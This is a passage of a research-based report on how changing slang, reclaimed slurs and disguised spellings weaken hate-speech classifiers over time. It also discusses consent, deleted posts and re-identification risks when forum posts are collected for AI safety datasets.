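Old words also acquire new meanings. "Snowflake" became a political insult, but people still use it to talk about the weather. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, started with more than 20,000 candidate words and compiled a lexicon of 19 English words with both a harmless and a derogatory sense. A classifier trained before such a change misses the insult, and a list that bans "snowflake" would also flag harmless posts about the weather.

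The targets of an insult can adopt it for themselves, as many LGBTQ people have done with "queer". *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate such words, defines reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or shared identity within the group. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) separates words that a group accepts as a name from anyone from words that members use only among themselves. The correct label can therefore depend on who is writing, information a classifier usually lacks. Old training data makes the problem worse if most of its examples are insults. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, the models wrongly flagged most reclaimed uses.

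People also alter spellings to get past filters. In Chinese, 深井冰 (shēnjǐngbīng, roughly "deep well ice") stands in for 神经病 (shénjīngbìng, "mentally ill"), which sounds similar. A filter that looks for the usual characters will miss the substitute. According to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026), Chinese online abuse has moved from direct insults towards sound-alikes, metaphors and code names.

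New slang terms and altered spellings mostly lead to missed harm, while reclaimed words mostly lead to false alarms. A word currently used with two meanings can cause both errors.

### Training on one period and testing on another

Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florio and others in which hate speech models' macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful text, fell by more than 10 to 15% on text written long before or after their training data. Early studies like this one used older and smaller models than today's.

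For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 1,000 Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. They tested a Llama 3 model trained on another dataset of Persian text written between 2020 and early 2023. Its macro-F1 was 0.88 on tweets from 2022 but only 0.58 on those from 2013.

Much of this apparent loss of 0.30 over about seven years has another cause, as results from two other models in the same experiment show. The table gives averages of their yearly scores.

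| Model | 2013–2015 | 2020–2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 trained on tweets from 2020–2023 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 trained on tweets from every year | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

GPT-5 was not trained on either dataset, but it also did much worse on the early years. The early tweets contain fewer hateful examples and more varied vocabulary, which probably makes them harder for any model. Training on every year reduced the difference from 0.27 to 0.16, so the mismatch in dates may account for about 0.11. The experiment also used recent data for training and older data for testing, so it measures the effect of unfamiliar language from the past. Newly invented insults could reduce performance by more or less than that.

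The results of a test on Singaporean text also need careful interpretation. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, written between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse at detecting hateful posts. The researchers argue that models rely too heavily on older associations between words.

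The published scores suggest a simpler explanation for most of GPT-4o's decline, a fall in the share of hateful posts in the test data. One small model in the test labelled every post harmless. The F1 of such a model on harmless posts is 2s ÷ (1 + s), where s is the share of posts that are harmless. The small model's scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 therefore imply that about 50% of posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

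Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 would still have fallen to about 0.63, because hateful posts had become rarer. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so the test could not show how the model handles slang that appeared after its training.

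Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolated the effect of new words in a second experiment. They used 341 pairs of sentences in which one sentence replaces an ordinary word with a recent coinage of the same meaning, so a model should classify both the same way. Six of the 20 models classified the two sentences differently in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Perspective did so in only 2.9% and had the highest macro-F1. Most of these coinages were probably not insults, so the experiment shows that new words can change a classifier's output, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier would miss a new slur.

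The same study found that a model's rank on four fixed hate speech benchmarks did not predict its rank on the Singaporean posts. However, the study ranked models on those posts by their average score over six years, so a model could rank low because it handles Singaporean content poorly in general rather than because it handles change over time poorly.

### Tests on unfamiliar slang

Another kind of experiment directly compares familiar and unfamiliar terms. Cui and colleagues compiled 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but carry a toxic meaning. They used Qwen2.5-7B to sort the terms into those it recognized and those it didn't, then tested several systems on 490 toxic sentences containing them. Qwen2.5-7B detected 71% of the sentences with recognized terms and 52% of those with unrecognized ones. Its accuracy was 93% on ordinary sentences without such terms.

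Dedicated moderation services did far worse. Perspective detected 6% of the 490 sentences, and four services from Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud detected between 0% and 26%. An operator relying on one of them could see good results on ordinary abuse while missing most of this slang.

Guo, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Pronunciation* that disguised spellings are also a problem for current detectors. They used 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, so the test covered disguises that people actually use rather than ones invented in a laboratory.

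Young people's slang produces a similar gap between those who use it and those who moderate it. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 expressions used by children and teenagers. They asked 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models what the expressions meant and whether they could be harmful. The young people recognised 92% of the safety risks, the moderators 38% and the parents 35%. The models recognised between 32.5% (Llama 3) and 42.3% (Claude).

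One of the expressions, "let him cook", can be encouragement or mockery, depending on the conversation. The models had to explain such phrases without seeing a conversation, which made their task harder than moderating a full exchange. The study also judged the models' answers against interpretations that young people had validated, which may have favoured the young participants. The models are old, and newer ones probably know much of this slang. Still, the moderators' score shows that hiring adults to label the text wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

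### Why a random split hides drift

Developers usually hold back part of their data for testing. If they choose that part at random, the training and test texts come from the same months. Suppose a slur appeared in mid-2022 and occurs in 200 collected comments across many threads. If developers train on 70% of the data and test on 15%, about 140 of those comments would be in the training set and 30 in the test set. The classifier would probably recognise the slur in the test, but its score would not measure how well it recognises a slur invented in 2024.

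A split by date puts text written before a certain day into training and text written after it into testing. A slur that first appeared after that day is then missing from the training data, as it would be for a classifier already in use. The developer can measure how performance changes with age by testing the same classifier on text written six, 12 and 24 months after its training data ends.

Foo and Khoo split LionGuard's data by thread and don't mention splitting it by date, so the same new slang could appear in both the training and test data. *LionGuard 2* uses a time-based split instead, but doesn't give the dates or the length of any gap between the training and test data.

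The first LionGuard's lower score on the new test does not measure drift, because the harm categories, the labelling models and the style of the texts also changed. Slang probably contributed little to the lower score, since the first version was trained on comments spread across the same four years.

A cleaner test would be to train two classifiers of the same design, one on text from 2020–2021 and the other on the same amount of text from 2022, and test both on comments from 2023 with the same labelling rules. The difference between their scores would show how much worse a classifier performs when trained on the older data. Some of that difference would come from changes in the news rather than in slang, since arguments about an election use different names from arguments about a pandemic. Recall and the false positive rate should be reported separately, because the share of harmful posts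 also changes from year to year.

Monitoring a classifier after release requires a lot of labelling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, a developer needs about 290 unsafe texts from each of two periods. If 6% of posts are unsafe, finding that many means labelling nearly 5,000 posts per period. A keyword search would find unsafe posts with less labelling, but mostly those containing terms the developer already knows.

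### How yearly losses add up

The following example uses assumed rates, because nobody has measured how quickly harmful slang is replaced on a Singaporean forum. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts that use known terms and 30% of those that use new ones. Each year, new terms replace a fifth of the remaining known usage. Recall is then 0.80 × the known share + 0.30 × the new share:

| Years since collection | Posts using known terms | Posts using new terms | Recall |
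|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% | 62% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 56% |

Recall falls by less each year, approaching 30%, because less of the known usage remains to be replaced. Retraining once a year with examples of the new terms would keep recall between 70% and 80%.

The loss of recall depends heavily on how well the classifier handles unfamiliar terms. With the rates Cui and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B, 71% and 52%, recall would fall only to about 64% after two years. Much abuse also uses words that hardly change, such as common swear words. If only a quarter of harmful posts depended on changing slang, overall recall in the first example would fall from 80% to 75.5% in two years. An operator might consider that acceptable without noticing that recall on the slang had dropped to 62%. In LionGuard's data, where merely "toxic" texts greatly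 outnumber "hateful" ones, average recall could easily hide a growing failure to recognise ethnic slurs.

### Keeping a classifier current

Collecting fresh posts is the most direct remedy, because it captures new terms and how people use them. Retraining can be quick. LionGuard 2's classifier takes about a minute to train on an ordinary processor, whereas training Llama Guard 3 for the same task took 16 hours on a specialised chip. New posts should usually supplement the old ones. In the Persian experiment, Llama 3 reached a macro-F1 of 0.79 when trained on all years together and 0.64 when trained and tested one year at a time, although the yearly training sets were also only a tenth of the size.

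Access is the main obstacle to collecting fresh text. Reddit's new restrictions will make recent posts harder to obtain than old archives. Because of HardwareZone's age check, a new scrape could contain fewer rude words even if people's habits had not changed.

Foo and Khoo suggest that a developer could also use active learning on the texts a deployed classifier receives. Usually, people label the texts the classifier is least certain about. This works for borderline cases, but a new slur may get a confidently low score, so annotators also need a random sample of the texts the classifier passed.

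Relabelling with an updated prompt costs less than paying people to label everything again. Foo and Khoo say their method can label a new dataset with only a change of prompt. But someone still has to supply that dataset and know which terms the prompt should explain. Relabelling the comments from 2020–2023 could correct earlier mistakes or apply a new definition of harm, but it could not add words that came into use later.

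Relabelling old comments with a new model can also introduce errors. Franzese and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive now as if they had always been offensive, so a new model could mark innocent uses as insults. The keyword list that selects comments for labelling needs updating too. LionGuard's list includes "wuhan" and "raeesah khan", a politician at the centre of a controversy in 2021, so using it unchanged on new posts would favour posts about old arguments.

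Maintaining a glossary is often the quickest way to update a system with a known term. For *Chinese Harm-Bench*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write down rules while checking real violations from a large Chinese platform. Whenever a harmful post matched no existing rule, the annotators added or revised one. Smaller models trained with these rules performed about as well as leading large models. A word list can also help with disguised spellings. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a method that matches sound-alikes against a list of toxic words, then uses a language model to discard harmless matches. The method requires no new training.

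A glossary entry should give both the harmful and the harmless meanings, with an example of each, or it will cause the false alarms described for "snowflake". A language model can apply a new entry as soon as it is added to the model's instructions. LionGuard's small classifier takes no written instructions, so its developers would have to relabel examples and retrain it. Someone also has to keep the glossary current, and the obvious candidates are the people who use the slang.

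Larger and newer models may need no local update for widely known slang. On Cui and colleagues' 490 toxic sentences, GPT-4o detected 56%, Qwen3-Max 86% and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. Gemini did equally well on terms that Qwen2.5-7B recognized and terms it didn't. Gemini wrongly flagged only about four of 134 harmless sentences containing new slang, so it was not treating every unusual word as an insult.

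A smaller model can catch up if it can search the web. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to look up unfamiliar terms, and it then detected 93% of the toxic sentences. On terms the original model did not know, detection rose from 52% to 94%. With similar training but no search, the model reached 85%, so most of the gain came from teaching it to suspect harmless-looking slang. But without search it often gave the wrong reason, which would make its decisions harder for a moderator to check.

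The test favours search, because the researchers included only terms whose toxic meaning appeared on the first page of Google results. A week-old insult on one HardwareZone board may not be explained online, and it won't be in a large model's training data either. For such terms, a developer still needs recent posts or someone who reads the board. Once the developer knows the meaning, a large model can label examples to train a small classifier, so the developer doesn't have to pay to run the large model on every message.

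## Did the people who wrote the posts agree to this?

Usually they did not, if agreement means knowing about a dataset and saying yes to it. They accepted the forum's terms and posted publicly, and developers often treat one or both as permission. In an early survey of Twitter users, most wanted researchers to ask first, although about half would have agreed if asked.

### Four kinds of agreement

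Reddit users give their broadest permission in the site's user agreement. *‘Scraping’ Reddit posts for academic research?* (Adams, 2024) quotes a version in which users keep their copyright but grant Reddit a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use their posts for any purpose and to authorise others to do so. That permission goes to Reddit, not to a developer who copies the posts from an archive. Users' acceptance of the agreement also reveals little about what they want, since they have to accept it to post and few people read such documents.

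Posting in public is a more deliberate choice, because the writer could have sent a private message instead. It lets strangers read the post, but Adams points out that users who regret a post can almost always delete it, and that copying the post takes this control away.

Medical researchers call agreement to a particular study "informed consent." The writer learns what the researchers plan to do, can refuse, and can usually withdraw later. This is the only one of the four kinds of agreement from which a developer can tell that the writer accepts the planned use.

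A community can also agree or refuse as a group. On r/schizophrenia, a Reddit forum about the disorder, moderators must approve all research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British team that analysed the forum's posts about receiving a diagnosis. According to a moderator, the team never asked for approval. The team anonymised the posts and published its results in June 2024, but retracted the paper after complaints from forum members and others.

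The moderators then polled their members, kept the approval rule and added a tag that users could display to opt out of research. Nobody used the tag, so the moderators removed it. Members may have trusted the moderators to decide, or may not have wanted a label next to their names. Moderators can't consent on behalf of everyone who posts, but researchers can see from a published rule that the community expects them to ask.

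### Which uses people accept

In 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 368 Twitter users. They recruited the respondents in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and based their main results on the 268 who mostly used a public account. Reagle cites the survey in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (2023) as evidence that researchers' assumptions can differ from users' expectations.

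Of the respondents, 61% had not known that researchers sometimes use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should need permission. Yet only 29% would have opted out of all academic research. If a university researcher had asked to use one of their tweets, 53% would have agreed, 14% would have refused, and the rest said it would depend. Many respondents seem to have objected more to the lack of a request than to the research itself.

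Their answers varied widely with the details:

| A tweet of yours is used and… | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| only a computer program analyses it | 17% | 53% |
| it is one of millions | 21% | 53% |
| a paper quotes it without your name | 26% | 48% |
| researchers read it | 37% | 38% |
| it is one of a few dozen | 47% | 29% |
| a paper quotes it with your username | 56% | 22% |
| you had deleted it | 64% | 16% |
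| nobody tells you | 67% | 17% |

A safety dataset has features from both ends of this table. It is large and mostly processed by machine, which most respondents accepted or did not mind. But annotators may read part of it, the writers seldom hear about it, and it may include posts they have deleted.

The survey is a limited guide to safety datasets because nearly all the respondents lived in the United States and the questions were about academic research, not products built by a company or a government agency. About 45% said their feelings could change depending on who was doing the research.

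Smaller studies of health research found a similar pattern. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* (Ford, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 47 reports, four of which studied users' views, with 232 participants in total. Users of a diabetes forum accepted research on combined data but disagreed about the use of individual posts. Australians aged 13 and 14 were open to research if researchers obtained consent and kept their information confidential. In a study of older American teenagers, most viewed research using Facebook profiles positively, and those who were uneasy were often confused about their own privacy settings.

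Opposition to AI training appears much stronger, at least among professional writers. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96% of authors opposed the use of their work for AI training without their explicit consent. But authors may lose income to a model that imitates them. Someone who wrote a one-line complaint on HardwareZone has less to lose, and a safety classifier produces a score rather than competing text. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how forum users feel about safety datasets, though it is a reason not to assume that attitudes from 2016 still hold.

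### The Bluesky backlash

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who worked at the machine-learning platform Hugging Face, uploaded a dataset of one million public posts he had collected from Bluesky's official data stream. The project page, quoted in *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, listed research on content moderation among the intended uses and ruled out extracting personal information about users.

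The dataset also recorded who had written each post. According to 404 Media, hundreds of people replied, outraged that van Strien had taken their posts without permission. Some of the reaction was abusive, and *A Spark of the Anti-AI Butlerian Jihad (on Bluesky)* reports death threats. He removed the data and apologised the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024).

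The few hundred angry replies show that a stated safety purpose and an official data source don't prevent a backlash. We can't tell from them what most Bluesky users thought, because people who didn't mind had little reason to reply. One person took his dataset down in response to the complaints, but within about a week other people had published more datasets of Bluesky posts, including one with almost 300 million posts.

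Researchers have continued to collect Bluesky posts for safety work. Majumdar and colleagues drew their moderation benchmark from a collection more than a thousand times as large as van Strien's.

### Why ethics boards rarely require consent

Institutional review boards at American universities check research on human subjects before it begins. Under federal rules, research involves human subjects if researchers obtain information through intervention or interaction with a person, or obtain identifiable private information. Copying a public post involves no interaction, and many boards don't regard the post as private, so they treat the project as outside their remit.

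For his study of deleted Reddit posts, Reagle collected public data about the posts without a review, but applied to his university's board before messaging the people who had written them. The board judged the interviews exempt from full review. The rules can therefore require more paperwork from a researcher who contacts writers than from one who copies their posts without telling them.

A board that finds a project outside its remit has not judged the project harmless. Many developers have no board to consult, because the federal rules mainly cover institutions that receive federal research funding. The rules would not normally apply to a Singaporean government agency or a Taiwanese telecoms company.

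Formal ethics review is uncommon in published Reddit research too. A 2021 review of 727 studies, which both Reagle and Retraction Watch cite, found that only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or a similar term. Some of the others may have gone through ethics review without mentioning it.

*Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 134 Reddit papers that do discuss ethics. It identified common concerns and methods that researchers chose for ethical reasons, but also gaps in what those researchers considered. The gaps are probably larger in Reddit research as a whole, since the review included only papers that discuss ethics.

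Researchers in two studies explained why they did not ask posters for consent. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, collected about 270,000 posts and comments on AI in education. They did not seek consent because their institution's ethics review treated the collection as public, low-risk and observational. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, studied 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions, most from forums for teenagers. They write that consent "was not practicable at this scale" and that seeking it would have meant contacting many minors about sensitive disclosures.

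The point about minors is stronger than the point about scale. Berkane and colleagues report that 86.6% of the writers appear only once and account for 68.4% of the posts, which implies about 1,300 writers. Reddit let Reagle send one message every 40 seconds when he contacted users. At that rate, a program could message all 1,300 in about 14 hours.

Getting answers would be much harder. About 7% of the people Reagle contacted responded. Among those using throwaway accounts, which people create for a single post or a short period, fewer than 2% did. At a 7% response rate, about 90 of the 1,300 would reply. An unexpected message about a post on loneliness or sex could also frighten a teenager, or a parent might see it. These are good reasons not to ask in this case, but they are also reasons to handle the posts with great care.

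### Testing the case for using posts without asking

The simplest defence of scraping is that the posts are public. Some users agree, and one respondent to the 2016 survey wrote that people who want privacy shouldn't post. But the fact that anyone can read a post doesn't settle what else they may do with it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people's expectations about how their information will be used depend on the setting where they share it, an idea she calls contextual integrity. Someone who posts about an eating disorder on a forum expects other members to read the post, but probably doesn't expect a stranger to label it and store it in a training set.

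Public availability is also a weak argument for using a post that describes somebody else. A person who asks Reddit for advice about a partner makes the partner's behaviour public too, and even the writer's informed consent would not cover the partner.

A second defence is that the risk to each writer is low. This is plausible for a harmless comment among 138,000 that a developer uses to train a classifier and then keeps private. It is less plausible if the developer publishes the text, because a search for a distinctive sentence may lead back to its writer. In the two 2026 papers, Yüce and colleagues release the full text with usernames replaced by codes, while Berkane and colleagues release only post IDs, because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. Both teams worked with public posts, so the risk of reusing a post depends on more than whether it is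 public.

The benefit to targets of abuse is a better reason for using posts without consent. If someone writes "ceca" as an insult on an open forum, Indian nationals in Singapore have an interest in classifiers that recognise it. That interest seems to outweigh the writer's wish to keep the comment out of a dataset, especially if the dataset doesn't name the writer. But the argument depends on the classifier reaching the people it is meant to protect, and it applies mainly to abusive posts, while most of the comments in LionGuard's dataset were safe.

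Developers can rightly reply that a classifier also needs harmless posts. They could ask permission for those and scrape only the abusive ones, but the two groups would then differ in other ways too. Volunteers who know about the project might write more carefully or be older, and the classifier could learn to recognise volunteers instead of harmless speech. At least some of the harmless examples therefore have to come from the same threads as the abusive ones.

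The remaining defence is that consent would bias the data, because abusive people would refuse. Whether this is a serious problem depends on whether a developer uses only posts whose writers agree (opt-in) or all posts except those whose writers object (opt-out). Suppose 10,000 people write one post each and 6% of the posts are unsafe. The response rates in this example are assumed:

| Rule | Harmless posts | Unsafe posts | Share unsafe |
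|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | 9,400 | 600 | 6.0% |
| Opt-in: 50% of harmless writers and 5% of abusive ones agree | 4,700 | 30 | 0.6% |
| Opt-out: 5% of harmless writers and 30% of abusive ones object | 8,930 | 420 | 4.5% |

Requiring people to opt in would leave only 30 unsafe posts, too few for this dataset to be useful. Those posts would also be unusual, since people who let researchers use their insults are probably joking or proud of them. Letting people opt out would keep 70% of the unsafe posts, and enrichment could largely replace the rest.

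Opt-out can still strip a dataset of most of its abusive posts if a few people wrote them. In the Twitter dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, a single objection could have removed nearly all the racist tweets. A developer might reasonably refuse to remove public abuse of other people while honouring every other request. A person should check the label before each refusal, because a model may have marked a harmless joke as hateful, and its writer would then be unable to withdraw it.

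An opt-out also requires writers to know the dataset exists and developers to act on their requests. Reagle notes that Pushshift accepted removal requests but at one point had a backlog of more than a year.

### Support forums and minors

The objections to scraping are strongest for support forums. Adams describes many of these as "safe spaces", where people discuss their struggles with others in the same position and local moderators oversee the discussion. Taking a post out of that conversation exposes it to readers who may interpret it differently. Adams discusses a public dataset of Reddit posts from 826,961 users, collected partly from forums about suicide, eating disorders and other mental health problems.

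This directly affects safety datasets because they need text about self-harm, and general forums contain little of it. LionGuard's developers filled the gap partly with posts from a collection covering r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. Data is therefore scarcest on topics where the writers are most likely to be vulnerable or under age.

People who post about wanting to die are not abusing anyone, so a developer can't answer their objections by pointing to victims. They might benefit from a chatbot that recognises the danger, but a filter might also block them when they ask for help. A developer therefore has good reason to consult moderators and people with lived experience before collecting anything, and to keep the text private. Ford and colleagues recommend consulting the groups concerned for research of this kind.

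### Deleted by the writer or removed by a moderator

Developers who discuss "deleted posts" often combine two different events. Sometimes the writer takes a post down, and sometimes a moderator does. Reagle counted them separately for the first 1,000 posts made from 1 March 2022 in each of several groups of Reddit communities, checking their status in August:

| Communities | Deleted by writer | Removed by moderators |
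|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | 54% | 48% |
| r/Advice | 47% | 43% |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 43% | 78% |
| 14 on mental health, addiction and similar subjects | 32% | 16% |
| 15 on technology | 20% | 38% |

The two columns overlap because a writer can delete a post that moderators have already removed. The figures cover only posts that open a thread. Comments, which make up most of LionGuard's data, are usually less personal, and people may delete them less often.

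Adams argues that researchers should treat deletion as withdrawal of consent. Anyone who justifies using posts on the grounds that they are public will find this hard to reject, because a post is no longer public once its writer deletes it. Users seem to agree, since 64% of respondents to the 2016 survey were uncomfortable with researchers using a tweet they had deleted.

Reagle interviewed 30 Reddit users. Ten had deleted posts because they feared exposure or didn't want the posts on their profiles, but nine had done so because they had received an answer or solved the problem. Sixteen were unconcerned that copies might survive elsewhere, and seven were mildly or moderately concerned. Most cared mainly about whether others could connect the posts to them.

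However, more than nine in ten of the people Reagle contacted did not reply, and those most worried about being traced were probably the least willing to discuss a deleted post with a stranger. A developer also can't tell whether someone deleted a post out of fear or just because they had found an answer. Leaving out every post its writer deleted is safer, and it makes a dataset of ordinary comments only slightly less useful.

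Removal by a moderator is different because the writer has not withdrawn the post and may have wanted it to stay. Removed posts are valuable because they contain the explicit abuse that is missing from a normal scrape. But some removals protect people. On r/relationship_advice, a program removes the text of posts that become too popular, partly to shield their writers from attention. A moderator might also remove a post because it gives a victim's address. A developer who keeps removed posts needs to know why they were removed and should restrict access to the text.

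To keep posts that moderators removed but drop those their writers deleted, the developer has to copy posts soon after they appear, then check later which ones have gone and who took them down. Most deletions happen within a week, and by day 40 Reagle saw only a few deletions or removals a day in each community, so one check after about six weeks would catch most of them. Reddit documents the status codes for deleted and removed posts poorly, and its new API restrictions will make such checks harder.

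A dataset can also contain copies of deleted posts. On r/AmItheAsshole, a bot reposts each new submission as a comment so that the discussion still makes sense if the writer deletes the original. A scraper that drops deleted posts but keeps the bot's comments would still collect the deleted text.

Publishing post IDs instead of text, as Berkane and colleagues do, lets later deletions take effect, but only if the next researcher fetches the posts from Reddit itself. An archive may still return deleted text. Reagle also notes that a dataset shared only as IDs shrinks over time, so other researchers can no longer reproduce the original results exactly.

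### Asking every writer

Johnson and colleagues decided to get each author's permission to use fan fiction from Archive of Our Own, a site with more than 15 million works, even though the site allows academic researchers to collect data about its stories. They wanted to test whether language models can judge how similar two long stories are.

The FicSim dataset contains 90 stories whose writers agreed to their use. The researchers left a comment on each story they wanted, with a link to a full explanation and a consent form. They promised not to criticise the stories, seek personal information or train AI models on the text, and anyone who uses the dataset has to accept the same ban on training. Writers could withdraw at any time without giving a reason, using a form the team committed to keeping open permanently.

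A member of the site's support staff told the team that comments were an acceptable way to contact authors, but the site later suspended the team's account for spam because every author had received the same message. The team appealed unsuccessfully. The researchers stopped collecting once the suspension ended and advise others not to repeat the process exactly.

FicSim shows that researchers can get individual consent when they need only a few texts. Its 90 stories, each at least 10,000 words long, make 4,005 pairs to compare. A safety classifier needs thousands of short texts, especially from people who have little reason to cooperate. If each of LionGuard's 8,375 unsafe comments had a different writer, and those writers replied as often as the people Reagle contacted, fewer than 600 would have answered at all. The writers of the dataset's 82 self-harm comments would have sent about six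 replies. These estimates are probably too high for abuse, because throwaway accounts break Reddit's rules more often than ordinary ones and their owners hardly ever reply.

The promise not to train models would also rule out the main use of a safety dataset, but it would still allow a test set, which can be much smaller. A developer could ask a few hundred people for harmless messages in their own dialect and use them to measure a classifier's false alarms. These people have a reason to agree, since a bad classifier would block their ordinary speech.

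## Can the writers be protected once their posts are in a dataset?

If developers publish the text, they can only partly protect its writers. Removing usernames does little, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence and find the original post with the writer's account name. The account's other posts may then reveal the writer's job, neighbourhood and habits. Keeping the text private protects writers much better, but it prevents outsiders from checking the data.

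### Searching for a quotation

In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tested how well researchers hide the people they quote. He took phrases of more than ten words from 22 studies of Reddit and looked for the original posts using Google, Reddit's search and a search site built on the Pushshift archive. In three of the studies, the researchers had removed usernames but quoted posts word for word. In the other 19, they claimed to have reworded the posts.

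He traced at least one source in all three of the verbatim studies and in 11 of the 19 others. His counts for each study add up to 38 of 41 verbatim sources found and about 53 of 135 reworded ones. Rewording helped, but many researchers had barely done it. One had only added an adjective to a 20-word phrase, and others had changed only the punctuation. Sources were also easier to find when a study named the forum and the year. The disguises that worked came mostly from studies whose researchers covered a dozen or more forums, reworded heavily or tested their disguises by searching for them.

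Reagle used phrases from four of the studies to find posts that their writers had since deleted. He didn't try to identify anyone, and he knew of no case in which a research report had led to harm for an online user. But he points out that people can be embarrassed, harassed or forced to abandon a long-held pseudonym even if nobody learns their real name.

Foo and Khoo print two HardwareZone comments word for word, including the "ceca" insult, each with the forum's name and the month. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility to AI on Reddit, does more to protect writers by paraphrasing every example, leaving out usernames, links and community names, and using author identifiers only to calculate totals.

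### From a posting history to a name

Re-identification means working out who wrote pseudonymous or anonymised text. It used to take a skilled investigator hours per account, which protected most people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have removed that protection.

The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. For ethical reasons, they did not try to identify anonymous Hacker News or Reddit users. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then received a description of each person based on their posts and tried to identify them. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between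 $1 and $4.

In a second experiment, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. Language models summarised what the posts revealed, found similar profiles and judged which match was most plausible. The program could decline to answer, and the researchers set its confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers it gave were right. At that threshold, it correctly identified 45.1% of the people, or about 445. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, identified 0.1% at the same precision, or about one person.

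Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page may not care about anonymity and may reveal more in their posts. Hacker News users also often discuss their work, which LinkedIn records. The same method could probably identify a much smaller share of HardwareZone users. However, the researchers argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary accounts, so an attacker could largely trust the matches it reports.

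### How much does a single comment reveal?

Many safety datasets contain separate comments without their writers' histories, which makes re-identification much harder. Lermen and colleagues measured how more text affects re-identification by matching Reddit users' posts in a large film community with their posts in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

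Enriching a dataset with comments from selected threads can rebuild part of a writer's posting history. LionGuard's developers oversampled flagged threads, so someone who wrote 100 comments in those threads would have about 17 in the dataset, while someone who wrote 100 comments elsewhere would have about one. If a dataset keeps usernames, or replaces each with a consistent code, it will hold the longest histories for people who argue about controversial subjects.

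A single detailed text can also be enough to identify its writer. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) examined 24 interviews with scientists who had mentioned their publications, and traced six of the interviews to specific papers, even though Anthropic had removed identifying details before releasing them. The interviews are much longer than most forum comments, and scientific papers are easy to search, so this success rate would not apply to a one-line insult. A long post asking for advice about a violent partner is a closer comparison.

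A dataset of short comments protects the writers only while nobody can find the original posts. Anyone who finds a live post by searching for its wording can open the writer's account and see the posting history that the dataset left out.

### Harms particular to safety data

A safety dataset can expose people even though every post in it was already public. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a discussion of research ethics, argues that information hidden among millions of files becomes more dangerous when research makes it easy to find. If LionGuard's dataset were public, for example, anyone could use its labels to list the 82 self-harm comments in seconds.

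The danger depends on what the label reveals. A person who wrote about suicide may not want an employer or relative to know. Someone who described abuse may be hiding from the abuser, who already knows many of the details and so needs far less evidence than a stranger to recognise the writer.

People whose posts are labelled hateful may face harassment or lose their jobs, even if the label is wrong or they wrote the posts as teenagers. In authoritarian countries, the state may retaliate against people for what they post. *Studying Politically Vulnerable Communities Online* (2018) describes a study that reproduced Chinese users' criticism of their government word for word, which made the posts searchable.

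Someone could also face retaliation for a racist post they didn't write if an AI agent wrongly names them as its author. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports that agents sometimes found the right person in their search results but did not choose that person. In 82% of these cases, they named a specific wrong person rather than giving no name.

Victims of hateful posts are in a worse position than the writers, because they have no account to delete and may never learn that the dataset exists. A post may name its target or describe a neighbour closely enough for others to recognise them, so removing only the writers' usernames does not protect victims. Removing names from the text helps, but it leaves in descriptions such as "the Indian guy who runs the shop under my block".

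### What each safeguard protects and costs

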